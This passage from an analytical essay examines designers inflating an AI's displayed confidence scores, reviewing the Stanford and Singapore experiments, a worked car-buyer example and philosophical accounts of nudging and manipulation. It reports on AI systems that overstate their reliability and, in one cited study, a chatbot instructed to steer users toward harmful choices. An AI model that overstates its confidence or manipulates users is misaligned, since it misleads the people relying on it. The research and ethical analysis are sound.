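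The researchers name several limits. The advice was generally more accurate than the participants, none of the tasks tested experts such as doctors making clinical decisions, and the researchers assumed that people's responses to the AI would not change as they used it. They add that other settings may need a different model of behaviour. The first limit is probably the most important, because an expert who is right more often than the AI could do worse by following its advice more often.

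### Repeated use

*Learning to Trust* (2026) later found that people can adapt substantially to an AI's confidence signals through experience. Regular users might therefore learn to discount an inflated score without anyone telling them it is inflated.

Users would need to find out which predictions failed, though. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The Stanford participants didn't get that feedback, and neither does someone who buys one car every eight years. The inflated score might keep working on these users for years, but it would work just as well after the AI became unreliable.

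### Successors and critics

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their adjustment on existing psychology instead of fitting a new model. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a designer can display 90% when the true figure is 80%. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who played loan officers. Participants' decisions followed the adjusted predictions more closely than calibrated but unadjusted ones, but they didn't report more trust in the system. The study didn't measure how often the decisions were right, so it supports the claim that adjustment increases reliance, but not that it improves results.

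The same approach can also be used to do harm. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes experiments that used a fitted model of human behaviour to alter an AI's explanations instead of its confidence. People made better decisions on most tasks when the researchers altered the explanations to help them, but harmful alterations could make their decisions less fair to a protected group. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations, so they could not have told helpful changes from harmful ones.

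The most direct criticism comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were calibrated and by only 2 when they were not. They conclude that distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simplified settings but is risky when the stakes are high.

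Their warning is reasonable, but their experiment did not test the Stanford method. In their "miscalibrated" cases, the AI showed high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones, so the labels were misleading. The Stanford formula raises every score but keeps them in the same order. The calibrated labels in the puzzle experiment were also unusually helpful, because high always meant right and low always meant wrong.

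In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) accept the Stanford finding. To explain it, they cite a theory by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that ordinary calibration is not enough because the user knows things about the case that the AI does not.

Much of the later work has reused the Stanford data without repeating the experiment. For example, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) fits a simulator of human behaviour to the art and sarcasm responses, then uses the simulator to optimise advice. Reusing the data can produce better methods, but it can't show whether new people would respond as the Stanford participants did.

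In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), Jason Collins, who studies how AI can improve financial decisions, criticizes the field for small samples, flexible analysis and missing data. He advises readers to change their beliefs only slightly until independent teams have replicated a result under a plan published in advance. He doesn't discuss the Stanford experiment, and his complaint about missing data doesn't apply to it, because Vodrahalli and colleagues put their data online. But the British test doesn't meet his standard for replication, because the same team ran it with the same questions.

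## A 70% score shown as 86%: is it a nudge, and does it manipulate?

Raising an AI's displayed confidence helps some users and harms others, depending on how much weight they give the number. In an invented example, an AI's predictions about old cars are right 70% of the time, but the app displays 86% beside them, the value the Stanford formula gives when a and b both equal 1.

### Two buyers and one score

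Suppose an old car has a 50% chance of needing a major repair within a year. A buyer and an AI use separate evidence to predict whether it will, and they disagree. The correct way to combine their predictions is to add their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is each one's confidence in their own answer, counting the AI's as positive and the buyer's as negative. If the total is positive, the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

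The log-odds are 0.62 for 65%, 0.85 for 70%, 1.10 for 75% and 1.85 for 86%. A buyer who is 65% sure of her own answer should switch to the AI's, because 0.85 − 0.62 is positive. If she is 75% sure, she should keep her own, because 0.85 − 1.10 is negative.

Two buyers, H and E, both judge their own accuracy correctly, so when either is 65% sure, she is right 65% of the time. H gives the AI's log-odds half weight, and E gives them full weight.

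| Buyer | The app displays 70% | The app displays 86% |
|---|---|---|
| H, 65% sure | 0.42 − 0.62 = −0.20, so she keeps her answer (wrongly) | 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30, so she switches (rightly) |
| H, 75% sure | 0.42 − 1.10 = −0.68, so she keeps her answer (rightly) | 0.92 − 1.10 = −0.18, so she keeps her answer (rightly) |
| E, 65% sure | 0.85 − 0.62 = 0.23, so she switches (rightly) | 1.85 − 0.62 = 1.23, so she switches (rightly) |
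| E, 75% sure | 0.85 − 1.10 = −0.25, so she keeps her answer (rightly) | 1.85 − 1.10 = 0.75, so she switches (wrongly) |

"Rightly" means she picks the likelier answer, which may still turn out to be false. The shift corrects H's one mistake, at 65%, where switching raises her chance of being right from 44% to 56%. It also causes E's only mistake, at 75%, where switching lowers her chance from 56% to 44%.

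This is a problem for asymmetric paternalism, the test of whether a policy greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. Suppose there are 100 disagreements. In 80 the buyer is like H and 65% sure, and in the other 20 she is like E and 75% sure. The shift adds about nine right answers among the 80 and removes two or three among the 20, so it does more good than harm and satisfies the inequality. But E loses at least as much in each decision as H gains, and she was using the score correctly until the designer changed it.

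The two confidence levels are convenient ones, so a wider range is a fairer check. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to start with any confidence between 50% and 80%, which makes her right 65% of the time on her own. Over 100 cars, the shift gives H about 1.5 more right answers and E about 1.7 fewer. If the range runs up to 100%, buyers are right 75% of the time on their own and are better judges than the AI. H then gains only 0.9 right answers and E loses 2.7, so the designer would need three buyers like H for every one like E for the gains to offset the losses.

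### The defence that the shift corrects what users take in

The best defence of the shift builds on the suggestion by Vodrahalli and colleagues that it helps people absorb the score. This defence is strongest if a = 2 and b = 0, which doubles the AI's log-odds, so the app displays 84% instead of 70%. H halves the displayed log-odds from 1.69 to 0.85, which is equivalent to 70%, so she now relies on the AI exactly as much as she should.

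The adjustment works for H at every level of confidence. When the AI is right 60% of the time, for example, the app displays 69% and H treats it as 60%. If the app displayed a true 70%, she would treat it as about 60%. If a confidence score is meant to give the user an accurate idea of the AI's reliability, only the false figure does that for H.

People sometimes do this for one another. A host whose friend is always half an hour late may tell him that dinner is at 7:00 when it is at 7:30. The friend arrives on time, and it would be odd to say the host misled him about anything he cared about.

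But a punctual guest who got the same invitation would arrive at seven, and E is like that guest. She takes the 84% at face value, and if she is 75% sure of her own answer, she wrongly gives it up, because 1.69 − 1.10 is positive. The Stanford formula is the same for every user, so it can't show H and E different figures. Bovens describes a similar problem with nudges that rely on statistics. Most people who make a certain choice may regret it, but someone who is an exception can correctly say that she won't. He finds nudges more worrying for such people than for those who share the usual weakness.

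The defence also assumes that H gives the prediction half weight because she misunderstands "70%". She may instead understand the number but distrust the app, which would be reasonable if she had only just downloaded it. The designer would then be exaggerating the score to someone who already suspects the app of exaggerating. Or H and the AI may both be relying on the car's mileage, in which case the prediction partly repeats what she already knows and she is right to give it less than full weight. The designer's records show only that H kept her own answer, which fits any of these explanations.

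This defence also doesn't fit the Stanford experiment. If people gave AI advice half its proper weight, the best correction would be to double the log-odds, which hardly changes a score near 50%. The researchers' fitted curve instead had a large b, so it raised the weakest scores most. Even with a and b both equal to 1, H would treat advice that is right 51% of the time as if it were right 63%, and advice that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 83%. Her estimate would be correct only when the AI's real accuracy is about 73%.

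Vodrahalli and colleagues interpret the jump in their curve as a sign that advice isn't useful to people until it reaches a certain level of confidence, perhaps because they don't revise their answers below that level. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people prefer clean decision boundaries. Both explanations are plausible, but they are about getting people to act on advice, which people can do without better understanding how reliable it is.

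A designer who wants to correct H's reading could first try a true statement. Parmer imagines a surgeon who considers doing something similar by telling a patient how many people an operation cures instead of how many it fails. The app could say that the AI is right about seven cars in ten and that buyers who use their own judgement are right about six or seven in ten. This might move H less than "84%" does, but it wouldn't mislead E.

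### Would an Econ ignore it?

The shifted score meets Thaler and Sunstein's main definition of a nudge because the buyer can still choose any car at the same price. But Thaler and Sunstein also say that a nudge affects Humans although Econs would ignore it. In *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, Hansen (2016) argues that this second description should be the fundamental one. The main definition only lists what nudges don't do, and Hansen thinks the items on that list follow from the comparison with Econs.

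In one of Hansen's examples, a shop sells a laptop with 300 GB of storage for $400 and another with 200 GB for $300. It then adds one with 250 GB for $450. All the labels are accurate. Nobody should want the $450 laptop, because the $400 one is cheaper and stores more. But the comparison makes the $400 laptop look good, and more people choose it over the $300 one. An Econ's choice between those two would stay the same, so Hansen counts the $450 laptop as a nudge.

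Thaler's exam marks are a similar case. Econlife (2017) recounts that most of his students were angry when they got a 70 but happy when they got a 96, although the percentage was the same. If 96 points were 70% of the total, the exam was out of about 137, and a student who knew that lost no information. An Econ, Thaler's term for a perfectly rational person, would have felt the same about both marks. The app also replaces a 70 with a bigger number, but it presents the 86 as a percentage, whereas the 96 was a points score.

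According to Hansen, an Econ's behaviour is affected only by her options, her preferences, and her beliefs or information. Displayed confidence is information, so an Econ who has no reason to doubt the app will take 86% as the probability that the prediction is right and act on it. In the worked example, E is such an Econ, at least in how she uses the score. The shift from 70% to 86% raises the weight she gives the advice by 1 in log-odds, but raises the weight H gives it by only 0.5. It therefore moves the more rational buyer further, which is the reverse of what a nudge should do on Hansen's account.

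The result changes if the Econ knows the formula. She sees 86%, subtracts 1 from its log-odds, gets back to 70% and acts as she would have anyway. Since the shift now affects only Humans, it seems to be a nudge. But she can disregard it only because she has learned the formula, which the app doesn't show its users. An Econ in a cafeteria, by contrast, can ignore the order of the food without knowing who arranged it or why.

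An Econ who suspects that apps inflate their scores, but doesn't know by how much, falls between these two and has to guess. If she assumes the usual inflation is about 1 in log-odds, she will read 86% as 70% even on an app whose predictions are right 86% of the time. So the shift can also make other designers' accurate scores less useful.

The answer is clearer under Hansen's own definition, by which the shift is not a nudge. The definition requires that an influence be worth using because of people's biases, habits or cognitive limits, and that it work by making use of them. The shift meets the first condition in H's case if her half weight is a bias. It doesn't meet the second. Her bias weakens the effect of the higher score, and the shift succeeds because she still responds to the number as evidence.

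Hansen quotes Sunstein as saying that providing information is "certainly a nudge". Hansen himself thinks factual information usually isn't one, because it is meant to influence Econs too, though he makes an exception for reminders, which work by making something salient. Both are discussing true information, so Sunstein's broader usage doesn't make a false figure an educative nudge.

The shift from 70% to 86% isn't a nudge in Hansen's sense, but that alone doesn't make it worse than one. He accepts that persuading people with a logical fallacy is a nudge, because the fallacy wouldn't convince an Econ. Suppose an app displays a true 70% and adds, "Our last prediction was right, so you can count on this one." That sentence would be a nudge by his definition and the 86% would not, but both mislead buyers. His definition classifies influences by how they work, so a designer needs a different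 test to decide whether she may use one.

### Is there a neutral number?

Thaler and Sunstein answer people who object to all nudging by arguing that some arrangement is unavoidable. The app has to display a number or leave it out, and buyers will respond to either choice. But the app differs from a cafeteria, where no order of food is correct apart from its effects on customers. The app has a correct figure, which its designer can find by counting how often the AI has been right. She can display 70% without deciding whether buyers should rely on the AI more, but to display 86% she has to decide that they should.

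The designer can object that neutrality should be judged by what a buyer takes in rather than what the app displays, because what she takes in affects her decision. H takes in 60% when the app displays 70%. A designer who knows that most of her users are like H and leaves the score alone is knowingly letting them underrate the AI. If neutrality means that people end up with the right idea, the neutral display is 84% for H and 70% for E, so no single number is neutral for both.

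This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a designer's responsibility ends once the number is true, though it doesn't make the score just like the food. Any display will leave somebody with a wrong idea of the AI, but some of these errors are easier for that person to correct than others. H can learn what 70% means from a friend, a statistics class or a better explanation on the screen, and then the true score will give her the right idea. E can't correct her error this way, because she already reads the number correctly and the number itself is wrong.

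The designer's argument also depends on the 70% figure she wants to replace. The AI is right 70% of the time, so H is mistaken to treat it as right 60% of the time, whatever H's tastes are. The designer can show this without appealing to the "purified" preferences that Hausman criticises, so her position is stronger than the paternalist's was with the chocolate mousse. But she can't rely on the 70% to show that H is mistaken and then treat the number on the screen as just presentation, like type size.

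There may be more than one calibrated figure. Suppose the AI is right about 60% of old diesel cars and 80% of old petrol cars, and the app covers equal numbers of each. The app could show 70% for every car, or 60% for diesels and 80% for petrol cars, and both displays would be calibrated. The second is more informative, and it will also make diesel buyers rely on the AI less. So a designer who shows only true figures still makes choices that affect people, but she can't show 86% for every car, because the AI is right less often than that.

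### Hausman and Welch's distinctions

The philosophers developed their tests for manipulation with examples from cafeterias, posters and television, so applying them to a confidence score takes some interpretation. Hausman and Welch's distinction between avoidable and unavoidable shaping is the easiest to apply. The designer could have left the score at 70%, so she can't defend the shift as unavoidable.

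Hausman and Welch also distinguish pushing people toward an option from counteracting a weakness in how they decide. A designer who thinks of H will say that the shift counteracts a weakness. She can add that it doesn't favour any particular choice, since the AI recommends some cars and warns against others. But their examples of counteracting, such as a cooling-off period, leave the person freer to go either way, whereas the shift always pushes the buyer toward the AI's answer. If the buyer's weakness were relying on the AI too much, the shift would make it worse.

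Showing 86% makes H's decisions less distorted and E's more distorted. H now treats the AI as right about 72% of the time, which is much closer to the truth than 60%, while E goes from a correct 70% to 86%. Hausman and Welch don't explain how to judge an influence that improves one person's deliberation while damaging another's. Counting the total number of good purchases wouldn't settle the question for someone who cares about each person's control over her own thinking.

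In another of Collins's extracts, they class false information with force and threats. All of these, like the exploitation of people's errors, aim to substitute someone else's judgement about what to do for the person's own. That fairly describes what happens to E. She weighed the evidence and would have kept her answer, but she changes it because the designer wanted buyers to follow the AI more often.

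It describes H less fairly under the version that displays 84%. The designer has no view about which car H should buy. She wants H to give the AI the weight it deserves, and H still combines the AI's advice with her own opinion and reaches her own conclusion. If every user were like H, it would be hard to say whose judgement the designer had replaced, although she would still have told them something false.

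### Can the buyer resist it?

Saghai would presumably classify the shifted score, like the inflated drinking figure, as a behavioural prod, because deception fails his test. He thinks people can safely use quick mental shortcuts when the information around them is accurate, but an environment with misleading cues is "hostile" to those shortcuts, a term he takes from Stanovich. "Trust the percentage on the screen" is a good shortcut for E as long as the percentage is accurate, but the designer has raised it from 70% to 86%.

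Saghai also warns that a policy designed to nudge one part of a mixed population may have a stronger effect on another, more vulnerable part. He holds those who run the policy responsible for any effects they could reasonably have predicted. The designer can predict that some buyers take percentages at face value. These buyers aren't vulnerable in the usual sense, since they are the ones who handle the number well, but that doesn't reduce her responsibility for their mistakes.

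The designer's best answer is that buyers can easily resist the shift. In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) restates his condition as whether a person can easily resist the attempt to get her to do something. The designer wants buyers to follow the AI, and she considered the shift because they so often refuse. A buyer who dislikes the prediction can close the app and trust her hunch.

This shows that a buyer can reject the advice, but she might want to rely on the AI only as far as its record justifies. Nothing on the screen lets her separate the 70% that the record supports from the 16 points that the designer added, so she can't resist the influence of the added points without also giving up the influence that is justified.

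*Shifting the concept of nudge*, a commentary on Saghai's article, argues that we have to judge from the affected person's perspective whether an influence is easy to resist. Saghai uses the average person as his standard for public policy, but an average of H and E describes neither of them. H can easily doubt the 86%, since she halves whatever the AI claims. But she would halve an honest figure too, so her doubt comes from habit, not from noticing the inflation. E has no such habit and nothing to make her suspicious. Judging each buyer separately therefore makes the shift look worse for E and only slightly better for H.

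Whether users can resist the shift also doesn't settle whether the designer may use it. Wertheimer (2013), in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, observes that Saghai considers some controlling influences permissible, and doubts that the definition does much to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Saghai's exception is for minor choices that public authorities influence for legitimate health reasons. It doesn't cover a private app for car buyers, and the choice of a car isn't minor, since a bad one can cost a family most of its savings.

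The stakes would be even higher if the user were a patient and the AI's prediction concerned an operation. Some philosophers think doctors should nudge patients to consent to the treatment the doctor considers best, and a few think this is a necessary part of obtaining consent. In *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, Simkulet argues that nudging is incompatible with informed consent. His position is strict, because "nudging" in that debate covers any influence that predictably changes behaviour without restricting options, including true statements that a doctor has worded carefully. Someone who rejects his position could still hold that a patient who bases her decision on an inflated probability has not given informed consent, because she needed the unadjusted probability to weigh the risks.

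### Can the buyer detect it?

Bovens requires that a watchful person be able to recognise each use of a nudge when it affects her. A buyer can't tell that "86%" is inflated by looking at it, however closely. She would have to keep a record of how the predictions turned out. After 30 predictions, she would expect about 26 to have come true and find that only about 21 had, which would be enough to make her suspicious. But if she bought one car every eight years, she would need 240 years to collect 30 results.

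Bovens wants people to be able to check for themselves, so it wouldn't satisfy him that an inspector with access to the company's records could quickly find the discrepancy. He compares permission to use subliminal images to a blank cheque, because the government could later insert something else. Similarly, a company with permission to adjust confidence scores "to help users decide" could raise them a little more each year without any buyer noticing.

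The designer might try to pass Bovens's test by publishing the formula on a help page. A watchful buyer could then convert every 86% back into 70%, which seems to be all that Bovens requires. The page might even sort the users well, if people who read numbers carefully, such as E, look up the formula while H never opens the page and keeps benefiting from the higher score.

This is the most promising way to save the shift, but it works only if the people who read help pages happen to be the ones who are good with percentages, and many people are only one or the other. E will usually have no reason to look, because "86%" is familiar and seems complete, whereas "86 points" would at least make her wonder what the maximum was. If H does read the page, she will convert 86% to 70%, halve its log-odds as usual, and be back at 60%.

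On Hansen and Jespersen's grid, the unannounced shift from 70% to 86% belongs in the same cell as the doctor's slanted wording, because the buyer deliberates but can't see how someone has influenced her. Unlike the buyer, though, the patient still gets a true figure.

### Does it give the buyer a reason?

The 86%, like the false 95% on the university's poster, gives the buyer a bad reason rather than bypassing her reasoning, so Levy's defence of nudging doesn't seem to cover it.

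The shift can still be defended in Levy's own terms. In a passage that Parmer quotes, Levy says that nudges dispose us to respond to considerations "in a way that reflects their actual reason-giving force". The AI's prediction has the force of evidence that is right 70% of the time. H gives it exactly that weight when the app displays 84%, but not when it displays 70%. If reasoning well means giving each consideration the weight it deserves, the false score makes H reason better about cars.

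But when the app displays 84%, E gives the prediction twice the weight it deserves (in log-odds). Even H's improvement is limited to the one decision. If asked how often the AI is right, she may well say "84%, according to the app", and she will mislead any friend who uses percentages as E does. H can also use the figure in other ways. If she compared it with a rival app's honest 80%, for example, she would halve the log-odds of both and pick the worse app.

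Parmer worries that a designer can rely on people's good reasoning and use it against them. E reasons well when she gives the stated probability full weight, compares it with her own confidence and follows the stronger evidence. The app's adjusted score still leads her to a bad decision. In Parmer's cases of manipulation, though, people serve the designer's ends, as the grocer's customers do when they buy his most profitable snacks. A designer who wants only to help buyers differs from the grocer in this respect, but E still has a car that breaks down.

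### What the designer intends

On Noggle's account, influence is manipulative if the influencer is trying to produce something she regards as faulty. Like the university with its false poster, the designer who displays 86% seems to be doing this, because she wants buyers to accept a number she knows is wrong.

A designer who uses the doubling formula with H in mind can answer that she wants H to rely on the AI as one should rely on something that is right 70% of the time, which is the response she considers correct. She doesn't want H to think that the AI is right 84% of the time. Like the host who said seven o'clock, she chose her words for their result, and that result is accurate. On this description, she isn't trying to produce anything faulty.

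The answer is better than it first appears, but it leaves out how the method works. H reaches the right weight by taking the displayed figure as the AI's real confidence and discounting it. If she thought somebody had picked 84% to influence her, she would have no reason to start from it. So the designer intends H to accept a falsehood as a means to getting her to act correctly. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether Noggle's condition applies to beliefs that the influencer wants only as a means. It would be strange if it didn't, because people who lie for someone's benefit nearly always want the false belief as a means to something else.

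E's mistakes are different because the designer foresees them but doesn't intend them, and may sincerely regret them. On an account based on intention, she isn't manipulating E. But she has still decided, without telling any of the buyers, that some who trust the number and use it properly will buy worse cars so that others will buy better ones.

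## The Singapore experiment: when wrong confidence scores make decisions worse

Raising an AI's confidence score can also make people's decisions worse. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an AI whose average confidence score was 10 points too high. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working without it were right 65% of the time.

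Researchers at the National University of Singapore recruited people online to look at photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and say which city each one showed. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage beside it, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script, with every answer and score fixed in advance.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned 126 people to three groups of 42. The AI was equally accurate in all three, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Participants did ten practice photos, answered questions about their trust in the AI, and then did 30 more photos. They never learned whether an answer was right.

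| Average confidence shown | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Both wrong displays lowered people's accuracy by about five points (p = 0.018 for each). The 70% display did much better than the other two, even though it was calibrated only on average. Scores between 55% and 85% can average 70% without each one matching how often the AI is right at that level.

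The high under-reliance rates may overstate how often people rejected good advice, because Li and colleagues count every case in which a person didn't switch to the AI's correct answer. Read literally, that includes people who had already given the correct answer. The differences between the groups are more informative. If the rates are shares of the photos that the AI got right or wrong, people who saw the 70% display and people who saw the 80% display both switched to a correct answer on about 19 of every 100 photos the AI got right. On every 100 photos it got wrong, people switched to a wrong answer about 8 times with the 70% display and about 12 times with the 80% display. The higher displayed confidence made people accept more bad advice but no more good advice.

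People who saw the 70% display may already have been accepting most of the AI's good advice. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, the person would have been wrong and the AI right in about 24 of every 100 cases, and people who saw this display accepted the AI's correction in 19 of every 100.

Few participants noticed anything wrong. When the researchers asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) answered correctly, compared with about 14 expected from random guessing. Most of the others thought the AI was well calibrated.

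### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues gave participants information to help them judge the AI. Before the practice photos, each person read a statement that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and ticked a box to confirm they understood it. After each practice photo they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photos.

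This time 74% of the people with the overconfident AI described it correctly. But the researchers had just told them the answer, so this mostly tests whether they had read and remembered it.

These people trusted the AI less than people who used the same AI in the first experiment. On a seven-point scale, trust in its confidence scores was 4.2 instead of 4.9, and trust in its predictions was 4.4 instead of 5.2. Some loss of trust in the predictions was reasonable, because they had learned that an AI showing 80% confidence was right only 70% of the time. But people with the calibrated AI had learned that theirs was about as accurate, and they rated its predictions at 5.0.

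Over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. The advice improved accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calibrated group's accuracy improved by 12.5 points.

The experiment can't show what disclosure does by itself, because everyone received the statement and the feedback together. Watching the AI fail on several practice photos may have reduced trust more than the statement did. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, and the researchers randomised people only within each one.

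The wording of the statement may also have mattered. Its example of an overconfident AI showed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example as a guide would read 80% as 60%. People who had read the statement adopted the AI's answers 46% of the time, close to the 40% among people in the first experiment who saw an average of 60%. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the underconfident AI. Its users read about an AI that shows 70% and is right 90% of the time, but they didn't adopt its answers significantly more often than before.

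Even if a designer published her exact formula, many people might not do the calculation, and might simply trust everything about the AI less.

### Why the Stanford result was different

The Stanford and Singapore experiments differ in several ways at once, so any explanation of why they disagree is an inference.

| | Stanford | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two-choice questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income | Three-choice questions about city photos |
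| People alone | 64% to 73% right | 65% right |
| Advice | 78% to 90% right | 70% right |
| Change to the scores | A formula fitted to people's behaviour | An average 10 points too high or too low |
| Information for participants | The advice is about 80% accurate | No feedback or statement about calibration in the first experiment |

The subject of the questions probably isn't the reason. One of the Stanford tasks was also about American cities, and the Singapore researchers used photos from an earlier study by the Stanford team.

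The accuracy of the advice is a better explanation. On the Stanford cities task, the advice was about 17 points more accurate than people alone, so following it more often was very likely to help. In Singapore the AI was only five points more accurate than people alone. With the 70% display, participants gained 11.9 points, going from 65% to about 77%. That is better than the AI, so they must have rejected many of its mistakes. Getting them to copy the AI more often lowers their accuracy toward its 70%, and with the 80% display they finished at about 72%. The Stanford participants who judged paintings stayed below the accuracy of their advice, so copying it more often improved their results.

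Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, because the predicted benefit shrank as the advice became less accurate. If the line through their two lowest predictions is extended to advice that is 70% accurate, it gives a loss of about 0.8 points. The loss in Singapore was 4.7 points, so the accuracy of the advice may explain only part of it.

The type of shift also differed. Li and colleagues studied how a badly calibrated AI affects people and didn't try to find the most helpful scores, so their result is weak evidence against an adjustment carefully fitted to users.

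The effect of raising confidence scores may depend more on where the scores start than on how the adjustment is fitted. Part of the Stanford inflation may have corrected scores that were too low. The Singapore groups also benefited from this kind of correction, with a gain 5.4 points larger at an average score of 70% than at 60%, but the gain was smaller again at 80%. Raising a score may therefore help until it is correct and then begin to hurt, at least when the AI is not much better than its users. When the advice is more accurate, too much confidence may do little damage, judging by the Stanford group that saw a very high score beside every painting.

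It could also have mattered that the Stanford participants had a figure for the advice's overall accuracy, whereas the Singapore participants had to rely more on the scores. The Singapore trust ratings offer little support for this, however, because trust in the AI's predictions was almost the same whether the average score was 70% or 80%.

### Experts who rarely used the score

An inflated confidence score can only help people who use it, and the 23 experienced trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* seldom seemed to use theirs. Each team saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what teams mentioned when they revised their answers. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Confidence scores accounted for 2.2%, and the decisions based on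 them were right only 52.3% of the time.

In one case, one AI showed 95% confidence in the answer the players had already given, while the other showed 80% confidence in a different one. The players correctly switched to the second answer because its explanation cited the question more closely.

The players had good reason to be wary of the scores, because different people had built the 16 AIs in the tournament, and 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another. The count includes only what players said, and a score may have influenced someone who never mentioned it. Still, a designer who inflated the scores in this tournament would probably have changed few decisions. By contrast, the labels in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment helped people a great deal when "high" always meant the answer was right. If people learn which scores are worth reading, they may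 stop looking at scores from an app that inflates them.

### The problem for a paternalist defence

The Singapore experiment shows that whether an inflated score makes users better off, as a paternalist would argue, depends on the AI and on the people using it. The imaginary car app is close to the bad case, since its AI is right 70% of the time and its buyers may be right about 65% of the time. Even a shift that helps at first could start to do harm if the buyers got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

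Users can't be expected to notice that confidence scores are inflated. Thaler and Sunstein count on people to opt out when a choice architect has misjudged them, but the people who saw inflated scores had no sign that they should. They rated the AI's overall capability at 5.2 out of 7, the same as the people who saw calibrated scores, who got much more from the advice. If both groups had been asked whether they were better off with the AI, as judged by themselves, they would probably have been equally satisfied.

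The designer therefore has to check the results. She could show the true score to a random group of users, compare how their decisions turn out with those of other users, and drop the shift if it stops helping. That would answer the objection that nobody knows whether the benefit is real, but it wouldn't give her the users' consent or protect buyers like E, who read the true score correctly.

Li and colleagues leave open whether designers may adjust confidence scores for good ends. They cite the Stanford experiment in discussing well-meant manipulation, warn that such manipulation could lead people into harmful choices when the stakes are high, and call for an industry standard. But they also object to hiding the score, partly because designers would lose the chance to improve results by changing how people perceive the AI.

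### Confidence that outlasts the AI

Working with an AI may also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. For each question, they rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

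People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer after it was gone. The gap first shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, and in the last 40 predictions it was still 0.30 smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. Feedback did matter, as the lasting effect was not statistically significant for the half of participants who learned after each question whether they had been right.

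Participants did not become more accurate, averaging about 64% across the predictions they made without the AI's help, so for most of them greater confidence meant worse calibration. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving any closer to its confidence level would have made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate people were also slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. That link disappeared when participants worked with the AI and did not return when they worked alone again.

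Li and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may account for some of the change. Most people began less confident than the AI, so anything that made them more confident would have looked like movement toward the AI's level. The researchers reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, but a few would probably have done so by chance.

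*Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises the result as an effect of working with a "high-confidence AI", which could suggest a comparison with a less confident one. All the participants used the same AI, so the experiment doesn't show that an inflated score would raise people's confidence further.

If using the app made people more confident in their own judgment without improving it, this could cancel the benefit of the shift. Buyer H, who gives the AI too little weight, switched to its answer when it showed 86% because she weighted that answer at 0.92 in log-odds, more than the 0.62 for her own 65% confidence. If checking several cars with the app made her 72% sure without making her a better judge, her own figure would rise to 0.94 and she would wrongly keep her answer. She might also be too sure of herself at a dealer's without the app.

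### When people find out

Another risk of a hidden adjustment is that people may discover it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied how people react when they learn that an AI has manipulated them. They instructed a chatbot to steer each person toward a harmful aim, then had 488 people in the United States ask it for advice. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. During the conversation, 238 participants saw labels that exposed the chatbot's tactics, while the other 250 learned about the manipulation only at the end.

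Those 250 then rated the advice as less accurate (3.9 on a seven-point scale, down from 4.9) and were less inclined to act on it (3.6, down from 4.2). They also rated AI assistants in general as less honest about what they are trying to do (4.5, down from 5.0), though their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind hardly changed.

The fall in general trust is hard to attribute to the discovery alone. Smith and colleagues first asked participants to rate AI assistants before the conversation, and nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so the conversation itself may have caused some of the fall. Participants also gave their later ratings straight after the discovery, when they were likely to be most annoyed.

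Neither experiment tested how people react to a deliberate, well-meant adjustment. The chatbot had a harmful aim and showed no confidence scores, so a car buyer who learned that a designer had raised a score for her benefit might be more forgiving. The Singapore participants saw inflated scores, but they heard only that the AI was overconfident, which sounds like a fault rather than a trick.

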